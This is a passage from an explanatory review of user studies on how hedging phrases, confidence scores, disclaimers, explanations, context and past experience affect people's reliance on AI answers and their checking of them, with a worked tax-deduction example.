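| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

(For the group without AI, "accepted" means that people gave the same answer without seeing it. The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so they don't add up exactly.)

A useful test of any style of hedging is the difference between the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong ones. If hedges only made people more suspicious of everything, both shares would fall by about the same amount and the difference would stay the same. With first-person hedges, people accepted far fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. They also agreed with the AI less often, and their confidence in its answers fell from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. The changes in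 agreement, accuracy and confidence were statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones.

This result is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one, so people couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers to reject. The hedges could still help by encouraging people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. In the impersonal group, people spent about 20% longer on questions with hedged answers.

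Comparing hedged and plain answers within each group gives less favourable results. First-person hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48%, and of right answers by 3 or 4 points, to 89%. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but they also reduced acceptance of right answers from 95% to 83%. So impersonal hedges caused some underreliance, which the comparison between groups does not show. People in neither group were significantly more accurate on questions with hedged answers than on the others.

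Much of the first-person group's advantage came from the answers without hedges. That group rejected 44% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while people who saw only plain answers rejected 33%. Seeing a few hedges may have made the first-person group more careful with all of the AI's answers. The group may also have happened to include more careful people, since it had only 92 members.

The benefit also depends on how often the AI is right. An impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way elsewhere, such a hedge would help only on answers that are less than about 57% likely to be right. For first-person hedges, the limit would be roughly 70%. If an AI that is right 90% of the time put an impersonal hedge on every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about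 9 points. This matters for real models because the same phrase may come with mostly wrong answers on hard questions and mostly right answers on easy ones.

More than half of the participants who saw hedges thought the AI couldn't properly answer those particular questions, for example because it had found conflicting information. In this experiment they were mistaken. Over time, users might notice that the hedges meant nothing and stop checking. Participants also received a flat $5, and the questions weren't about their own health, so they had less reason to check than a worried patient would.

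Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. That is plausible, but when they compared the two directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges. Microsoft nevertheless includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that…", combines a first-person hedge with a number, a combination Kim and colleagues didn't test.

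### Hedges that match the model's confidence

A hedge can also help by marking the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues studied this use. They call the difference between a model's calibration and its readers' calibration the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's internal confidence and the readers' estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

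The researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", to see whether better wording could narrow the gaps. Each participant saw these at random, and the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, "I am not sure" matched an internal confidence of 65% or less, and "I am sure" matched anything above 75%.

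| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o, readers' confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's internal confidence, which was somewhat too low.

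These figures are slightly inflated because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Across all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUC averaged 0.65 and their ECE averaged 0.20, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave similar results.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgment. Readers had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

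Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its internal confidence warrants. Training on human preferences may reward detailed, persuasive text. After choosing an answer, a model may also write whatever best supports it.

The experiment measured users' beliefs, not consequential decisions. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and their pay didn't depend on the estimate. On the multiple-choice questions, they had to choose an answer even if they correctly doubted the model's. The taxpayer can decline to claim a doubtful deduction, so matched wording might improve her decisions even though it didn't improve the participants' choices.

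How much she would gain depends on her threshold. If the model's internal confidence were well calibrated, a switch to "I am sure" at 75% would suit her perfectly. It would be much less useful to someone with a threshold of 95%, who needs to tell an 80% answer from a 99% one but would see "I am sure" on both.

Kim and colleagues let people check answers but gave them uninformative hedges. Steyvers and colleagues studied informative hedges but told people answering the short-answer questions not to look anything up. An experiment that gave people informative hedges and let them check answers would be closer to ordinary use, and could well show a larger benefit than either study did.

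### Medium uncertainty and warnings about risk

In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 participants played Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue points to several words on a board. They received simulated advice from a language model, worded to express low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

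The improvement in performance is welcome, but the pattern is odd if the hedging phrases were telling people how accurate the advice was. Less accurate advice should express more doubt, so one would expect the best level of doubt to change with accuracy. Perhaps people work better with an adviser that sounds moderately confident. That would be a reason to prefer a moderate tone, but not evidence that people can use it to separate good advice from bad. Higher trust also isn't an advantage when the advice is poor. Xu and colleagues recommend improving accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

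Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested general warnings in an experiment with 500 Americans on the use of chatbots for health information. Of these, 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example conversation. Some cards were specific to health, and some participants also read about how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

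The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explanations of how the models work had no clear additional effect. The cards also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but had no measurable effect for emotional companionship.

Overall, the cards did not make participants more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The cards did raise confidence among participants who already knew more about language models. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

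These results don't show whether participants would have made better decisions. Zhou and colleagues point out that they measured people's certainty about when to rely on AI, not whether their reliance was appropriate. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer. The fall in trust could mean that people would ignore more bad advice, more good advice, or both.

### Do people reject more wrong answers, or just more answers?

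By this standard, first-person hedges have a better record than impersonal ones, though the direct comparison is inconclusive. A blanket disclaimer is the same under every answer, so it can't help users tell reliable answers from unreliable ones and can improve decisions only by prompting them to check. Zhou and colleagues note that persistent disclaimers reduced overreliance in earlier research, though the effects varied across tasks and users. Their own experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because every group saw it.

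The evidence for numerical probabilities is stronger, but it comes from a different setting. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, people who weren't given probabilities salted 44 percentage points more often on nights when it was worthwhile than on other nights. With probabilities, the difference was 61 points, so the probabilities clearly helped people tell when to salt and didn't just make them more cautious. By contrast, the confidence scores in the income-guessing experiment by Zhang and colleagues didn't make people's final answers more accurate.

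Seeing a model's numerical confidence can also make people too sure of their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer and its numerical confidence became more accurate, from 62% to 70%, but their confidence in their own answers rose more, from 69% to 85%. Their overconfidence grew from 6 points to 15. People who check answers only when they feel unsure could therefore check too little, even though their answers have improved.

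None of these experiments compared numbers with hedging phrases on the same questions, so they don't show which is better. The choice may also matter less than the rest of the message. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared generic, descriptive and hedged messages in a task where people had to accept or reject an AI's moves. People accepted 21 percentage points fewer wrong moves with descriptive messages than with generic ones. Their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones improved by almost the same amount, which implies that they accepted right moves about as often with both kinds of message. The AI also seemed no less confident to them when its messages were descriptive.

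Hedged messages made the AI seem much less confident than descriptive ones did and reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, though this drop was barely significant (p = 0.049). It could reflect better judgment or just more caution, depending on how many right moves people also rejected. The effect of the descriptive messages is easier to interpret. It suggests that messages can help people get better at rejecting wrong advice without expressing doubt, if they give people more information to judge the advice by.

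## Experiments that vary context and past experience

People may respond differently to "I'm pretty sure" depending on whether they are asking about algebra or law, or whether they have just seen the same model make several confident mistakes. Researchers have varied factors like these and measured how often people relied on similarly worded answers. Identical wording can lead to different decisions, so most of these researchers conclude that calibrating a model's text isn't enough. But the differences are often small, and some may be sensible.

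### The reliance game

Several of these experiments use a simple game, which *Relying on the Unreliable* adapted from earlier research. The player sees a trivia question, such as the capital of Palau, and a reply from an AI agent called Marvin that begins with a phrase like "I'm certain it's". She either relies on Marvin's answer or says that she will look it up later. Relying earns a point if the answer is right and loses a point if it is wrong, while looking it up scores zero, so her decision threshold is 50%. The capitals are obscure, so most players have little besides the wording to judge the answer by.

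Twenty-five people saw 106 of these openings without the answers that followed. They relied on 89% of the phrases of certainty (such as "I'm certain it's"), 86% of the plain statements (such as "The answer is") and 10% of the hedging phrases. The high reliance on plain statements is a problem if models leave out signs of doubt, and the 2023 models in the same study rarely included any unless the prompt asked for them.

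Players were more cautious about the phrases in between. Only 44% relied on "I think it's" and 56% on "It's very likely it's", although people on average take both phrases to mean more than 50%. Anyone who reads them that way should rely on both if the threshold is 50%. But the scoring seems to have started only with later groups, so these players had no particular reason to use that threshold. Each percentage could also easily be off by 20 points, since there were 25 people.

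Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each. They saw Marvin's full answers, half of which were wrong, and learned after each round whether they had decided correctly. For one group, Marvin's certain-sounding answers were always right and the hedged ones always wrong, which is an extreme form of calibration. In the early rounds, these players relied on 94% of the certain-sounding answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and 1%. So people can learn what an agent's phrases mean quite quickly, though this lesson was unusually easy because a real model's certain-sounding answers are sometimes wrong and its hedged answers are often right.

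### Was it a mistake to rely on the overconfident agent?

For another group, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated in the remaining 30. During the first 20, players relied on 81% of the certain-sounding answers although only 66% were right, which *Relying on the Unreliable* calls overreliance.

The game's payoffs suggest otherwise. The figures imply that 15 of the first 20 answers sounded certain and that 10 of those were right. Relying on all 15 would earn 10 − 5 = 5 points, and relying on none would earn zero. Players relied on 73% of the wrong ones, and therefore on about 85% of the right ones, which would earn about 4.9 points, so they could hardly have done better without knowing the capitals.

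The same behaviour would be a mistake at higher stakes. The taxpayer, whose threshold is 75%, would lose an average of $33 per claim if she acted on advice that was right two thirds of the time. The experiment can't show whether players would have trusted the advice as much at those stakes.

### After the confident errors

The overconfident Marvin did more harm later. In the last 30 rounds his phrases were perfectly reliable, but players who had seen his confident errors decided correctly only 86% of the time, making about four mistakes on average. Players who had instead seen him hedge on five right answers decided correctly 98% of the time, making fewer than one mistake on average.

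Players in the overconfident group relied on 9% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong. That accounts for only one or two of the four mistakes, so most of the rest were probably rejections of certain-sounding answers that were right. Those rejections were a mistake even given what the players had seen, because certain-sounding answers had been right two thirds of the time in the worst rounds and always since then. The lasting effect of overconfidence in this game was mainly that players relied on the AI too little.

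The size of the effect is uncertain. Players' pay didn't depend on their scores, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude people who weren't trying. The cutoff may also have removed some of the people the errors had confused most.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern when confidence was shown as a percentage and participants bet real money. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

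One group saw 60 ordinary questions. Another saw 10 ordinary questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, and then 45 more ordinary questions. The confident errors lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5, and the share of correct judgments from 89% to 78%. After the errors, people earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the first group. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence instead of the confident errors. Their bets fell less, but they earned almost as little, at 4.2 cents per question.

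Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but people were betting on their own judgments of whether the AI was right. Someone who was sure it was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A smaller bet therefore shows that people felt less able to tell when the AI was right, which isn't quite the same as being less willing to rely on it.

The confidence scores on the ordinary questions weren't calibrated in the usual sense either. Every answer with more than 55% confidence was right, and every answer with less than 45% was wrong. A perfect player would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly, so the group without errors, at 89%, came close to the best possible result. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and people learned to use them even though answers with 60% confidence were always right.

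In a further experiment, the number of confident errors varied:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Total earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The figures are a bit erratic, but more errors generally meant lower earnings. After five errors, people's judgments had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets were still more than a fifth lower. By then they were earning less mostly because they bet too cautiously, since a person who is right 90% of the time earns the most on average by betting the full 10 cents every time.

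Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the questions mixed trivia and mathematics and all the confident errors came from one subject, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other. Some spread is reasonable, since a confident mistake in mathematics is evidence about the system as a whole. But it could lead users to distrust good answers from a model that is unreliable on one subject and excellent on another.

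Exaggerated confidence helped people in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, but these results add to the doubt about whether it would still help once users could see the errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between the two experiments, because the earlier one didn't look at effects over time.

### Learning to correct for an overconfident AI

People can adjust to an overconfident AI if it is consistently overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence. After each judgment, participants learned whether the AI was right, and they earned a cent if they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time.

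| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they did as well as people whose AI had standard confidence. Only reversed confidence scores caused lasting problems, and 44% of the people who saw them never really learned to interpret them.

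Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the user behaves as if the probability of a right answer were v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

The term b is her general trust in the AI, and w is her sensitivity to its confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to her surprise, the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and v. With the overconfident AI, general trust b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while sensitivity w rose from about 0.6 to 2.8. At first, people acted as if a stated confidence of 60% meant a 70% chance that the AI was right, and 90% meant an 87% chance. By the end, they acted as if 60% meant about 32% and 90% meant about 99%.

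Differences between the tasks may explain why the other two experiments found lasting damage and this one didn't. Li and Steyvers' AI was overconfident by the same amount throughout, so users could learn a stable rule. In the other experiments, the five confident errors broke a pattern that held in all the other rounds, and players couldn't know whether such errors would happen again. Unpredictable overconfidence may be worse for users than constant overconfidence. Experience also seems to have worked better than the warnings in the city-photograph experiment, where people who knew that their AI was overconfident did no better than people who didn't.

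All of this learning depended on feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which participants got no feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an assistant, in most cases GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

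When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference, and participants had apparently not noticed that the second assistant was wrong every time.

Even feedback had limited effect when people were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 61% of people, compared with 95% for one that had been right all four times. People who had seen the wrong answers were aware of the poor record and rated how often the assistant was wrong at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Many of them followed it anyway, perhaps because it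 gave reasons and they had none of their own.

This matters for most real uses of chatbots, where feedback is slow or never comes. The taxpayer may learn about a bad deduction two years later, or never if nobody audits her. She can't correct for a model's overconfidence unless she finds out which of its answers were wrong.

### Greetings, an agent's usual confidence and subject matter

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the reliance game to test context more directly. They ran three experiments with 50 people each. Every participant played with several agents, so the researchers could compare how the same person behaved with each one. Players saw only the agents' openings, not their answers, and they knew that their pay didn't depend on their points.

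In the experiment on greetings, two agents used the same phrases, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings made the agent seem 33% warmer and 8% more competent. They raised reliance by only 1.7% on average, or about one extra decision to rely in every 60. The most effective greeting raised reliance by 2.9%, and "I'm here to help" raised it by 0.1%.

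The much larger figure in the paper's abstract, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent, comes from a correlation. Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how much more competent they rated the greeting agent than the other agent, and reliance differed by 30% between groups. Players gave these ratings after the game, and someone who has just relied on an agent many times may rate it highly for that reason. The reported correlation of 0.96 is between group averages, which hide most of the variation between people. Among individuals, perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57.

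*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a separate experiment with 407 people, also found no clear average effect of a warm tone on how much an interaction changed people's confidence (estimate −1.9, 95% confidence interval −6.5 to 2.8). So greetings are probably not a major cause of overreliance, at least in short experiments.

Another of the three experiments compared a usually confident agent with a usually unconfident one. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" for 20 of their 30 answers. For the other 10, the confident agent used phrases of certainty and the unconfident agent used hedging phrases. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the unconfident one. (The text of the paper gives 49% and 54%, but the difference is the same.)

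Zhou and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 62 for this difference. They calculated it from 1,000 random resamples of the data and seem to have treated each resample as a separate observation. This makes the statistic grow with the number of resamples, which researchers can choose freely. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives about 1.97, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same problem affects the other significance tests in the paper. A test that accounted for the same people playing with both agents might give a stronger result, but for now the effect is plausible but not firmly established.

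If the effect is real, it makes some sense. "I'm pretty sure" is the strongest thing the unconfident agent ever says, so a player could reasonably guess that it marks the agent's best answers, while the same phrase from the confident agent marks its worst. People make similar adjustments for each other, such as taking "not bad" as high praise from someone who rarely says anything stronger.

The result is also evidence that perceived competence doesn't simply cause reliance. Players relied more on the unconfident agent's moderate phrases than on the confident agent's, even though they rated the unconfident agent as less competent (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5) and fewer wanted to play with it again (40% against 74%).

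The last of the three experiments varied the subject:

| Wording | Mathematics | Algebra | Philosophy | Religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of certainty | 90% | 87% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Moderate phrases | 59% | 60% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Hedging phrases | 15% | 12% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

People relied on moderate and hedging phrases about 5 to 10 points more often for mathematics and algebra than for the other subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of AI as a calculating machine, which they call ironic because chat models don't really calculate. This is less ironic now, because current models are very good at mathematics, and people may be right to rely on them more for it. Players may also have felt that they couldn't easily look up an answer in abstract algebra. If so, the subject affected how they viewed the option of looking up the answer rather than how they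 interpreted the phrase.

### The same game in four languages

Languages differ in how their speakers express certainty and doubt. Japanese speakers, for example, use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely than English speakers do. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, checked whether models and their users follow such customs. They tested GPT-4o and two Llama models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Then they had bilingual people play the reliance game in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. They left out Mandarin because the models produced hardly any hedging phrases in it.

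GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, while 96% of its English answers used phrases of moderate or strong confidence. Japanese users relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, including hedges, so the extra hedging may not protect them. Discounting a hedge is reasonable if speakers hedge out of custom, because the hedge is then weaker evidence of doubt.

To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiply how often people rely on phrases of certainty by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures are:

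| | Reliance on phrases of certainty | Certain-sounding answers that were wrong | "Overreliance risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The risk of overreliance is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. GPT-4o's errors, which were 1.3 times as common in Japanese, contribute more to that gap than people's reliance, which was 1.2 times as high. "Overreliance" is a questionable name for the product of these two rates, because it counts every wrong answer that people accept, even when relying on the model was their best policy. The measure also doesn't account for how often a model sounds certain in each language.

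This experiment is weaker evidence about identical wording than it may seem, because the phrases came from the models' own answers in each language, and annotators sorted them into strong, moderate and weak with only fair to moderate agreement. There were only five strong phrases per language, so the Japanese ones may have been stronger. Reliance also varied more between studies than between languages. The bilingual players relied on English phrases of certainty 66% of the time, compared with 89% in *Relying on the Unreliable* and 95% in the experiment with the confident agent.

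### Persuasive explanations

Context can also include the rest of the model's reply. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

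The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but reliance rose significantly only with the neutral explanations (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language deterred people. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions.

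In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may explain why people followed the predictions more often without doing better. But the experiment could easily have missed a small change in accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether or not it is right, their accuracy should rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points.

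### How much context matters

Wording still has by far the largest effect in these games. In the experiment with the confident and unconfident agents, players relied on 95% of the phrases of certainty and 10% of the hedging phrases, a difference of 85 percentage points. The agent's usual level of confidence changed reliance on moderate phrases by 5 points, while the subject changed reliance by up to 10 points and greetings changed it by less than 2. Someone who knew only the wording could predict the players' decisions fairly well.

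Differences of this size do little harm to a single user. Suppose the unconfident agent's answers are only 30% likely to be right when it uses moderate phrases, so relying on them is a mistake that loses an average of 0.4 points in the game. If the context leads people to make this mistake 5 percentage points more often, they lose an extra 0.02 points per question. The total harm could still be significant for a model with hundreds of millions of users, particularly if some of them ask about medicines.

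Past experience has larger effects, but most of them are reasons to calibrate AI. The lasting damage in *Relying on the Unreliable* and in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment began with confident but wrong answers. A calibrated AI that states 85% confidence would give five wrong answers in a row less than once in 10,000 tries. If a model is calibrated from the beginning, its users should rarely see errors like those in these experiments.

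The comparison between the confident and unconfident agents is a better argument against looking only at the text. Both agents could be perfectly calibrated, with "I'm pretty sure" right equally often for each, and people would still rely on the phrase more when the unconfident agent used it. Checking the agents' wording against an answer key would not reveal this difference. But Zhou and colleagues hid the answers, so their experiments can't show whether users relied too much on either agent. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the game with answers of known accuracy and pay players according to their scores.

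## Whether users check answers, in experiments and in real conversations

Most of the experiments so far gave people two options, to follow an answer or not. In ordinary use, people can also check the answer by searching the web, opening a source, asking somebody or questioning the model again. Several studies from 2026 recorded checking directly. They suggest that how much people check depends mostly on the person and the task, and only a little on how the model words its answer.

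### When checking pays

Suppose a check costs c and always reveals whether the answer is right. The user then acts on the right answers and drops the wrong ones, which earns her pG − c on average. That beats acting unchecked if (1 − p)L > c, and it beats dropping the answer if pG > c. She should therefore check when

c/G < p < 1 − c/L.

If looking up a deduction costs the taxpayer $40 of her time, she should check recommendations that are between 40% and about 87% likely to be right. With the calibrated model from the first example, she would claim the 90% deductions without checking and look up the 60% ones, making $4,000 instead of $3,000. If a check cost only $15, she should look up both groups. Checking is worth the most, $75, at her decision threshold of 75%, where she would otherwise be indifferent between claiming and not claiming. She should therefore never check a deduction if doing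 so costs more than $75.

Real checks miss some wrong answers. If the taxpayer's check still costs $40 but catches only half of them, checking is not her best option at any level of confidence. Below 76%, she does better to drop the answer than to check it, and above about 73%, she does better to claim it unchecked.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study a worker who can hand a task to an AI, choose how hard to check the result, and redo the task herself if she finds an error. In their model, the net value of checking with effort s is

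(1 − P(AI right)) × φ(s) × V − C(s),

where φ(s) is the chance of detecting an error if there is one, V is what redoing the task is then worth to her, and C(s) is the cost of the effort. The better the AI, the smaller the first factor, so a rational worker checks less as models improve. The worker's best policy can also jump. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors may do quite different things, one checking the AI's work and the other passing it on unread. And if the employer loses more from an error than the worker does, a worker who checks exactly as much as suits her will check too little for her employer. A low rate of checking is therefore not a mistake in itself.

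People describe their own habits in similar terms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they adapt their checking to the consequences of an error. One participant gave three reasons to check an answer: an error would matter, they didn't know enough to judge the answer themselves, or it looked illogical. These correspond roughly to L, to the reliability of an unaided judgment, and to p. People also have limited effort for a whole day of questions, and the simulated users in *PA-User* (2026) accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left.

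### Doubt about words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A long answer may contain one shaky claim among ten solid ones, and a single percentage for the whole answer doesn't tell the user where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. There were four groups of 48:

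- The first saw no uncertainty.
- The second saw one score for the whole answer, as a bar.
- The third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own score (relation-level uncertainty).
- The fourth saw each word shaded by the probability with which the model had generated it.

Everyone could open the answer's links or use a search panel, and the software recorded both.

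| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with AI | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each relation | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the word-level marks changed agreement significantly, and they raised it. People accepted both right and wrong answers about 6 percentage points more often, so the marks didn't help them tell the two apart. Perhaps a page with only a few red words looks reassuring. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

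The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group shown no uncertainty. They also opened fewer links, but the paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so only the direction is usable. Twelve of the 48 people who saw the diagram reported not checking at all, compared with four or five in each of the other two groups shown uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking, and they warn designers about this.

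The warning may be a little too strong. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group shown no uncertainty had no significant difference between the two. Some of the searches that the diagram group skipped may have been unnecessary. But the searches they did make didn't improve their accuracy. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got half of them wrong.

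The experiment also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays looked different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty. None of the estimates was calibrated, so better-calibrated estimates might have helped more.

### Confidence labels and habits of checking

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 participants. In the survey, 39 people said they never verify a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always do. The rest said they check sometimes, mostly by looking online or reading the sources the chatbot provides. Asking the chatbot how confident it is was among the least common methods.

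In the interviews, people interpreted confidence scores differently, which is one possible reason a score might not prompt a check. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. Others showed only source icons, or nothing extra. The researchers varied confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

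People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for people who saw low confidence. That difference, about a sixth of a standard deviation, is tiny for labels that ought to separate a good answer from a probably wrong one. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Nobody had to decide or check anything, so people had little reason to pay attention to the labels, which Warren and colleagues suggest may be why the effects were so small.

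Checking also varies widely between people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is better evidence than asking them afterwards. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. People's prior attitudes, including their trust in chatbots, predicted checking better than the properties of the answers did. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened were links the chatbot had supplied.

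Yazan and colleagues describe people who always checked as underrelying and people who never did as overrelying. Neither label is quite fair, because anyone who cares about the answer has good reason to check everything when a chatbot is wrong half the time, and never checking may also be sensible if a right answer is worth ten pence.

Checking again did not guarantee a better answer. People who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but people who searched the web in the ordinary way were not. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so this result may not hold for easier ones.

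### Planted errors and logged behaviour

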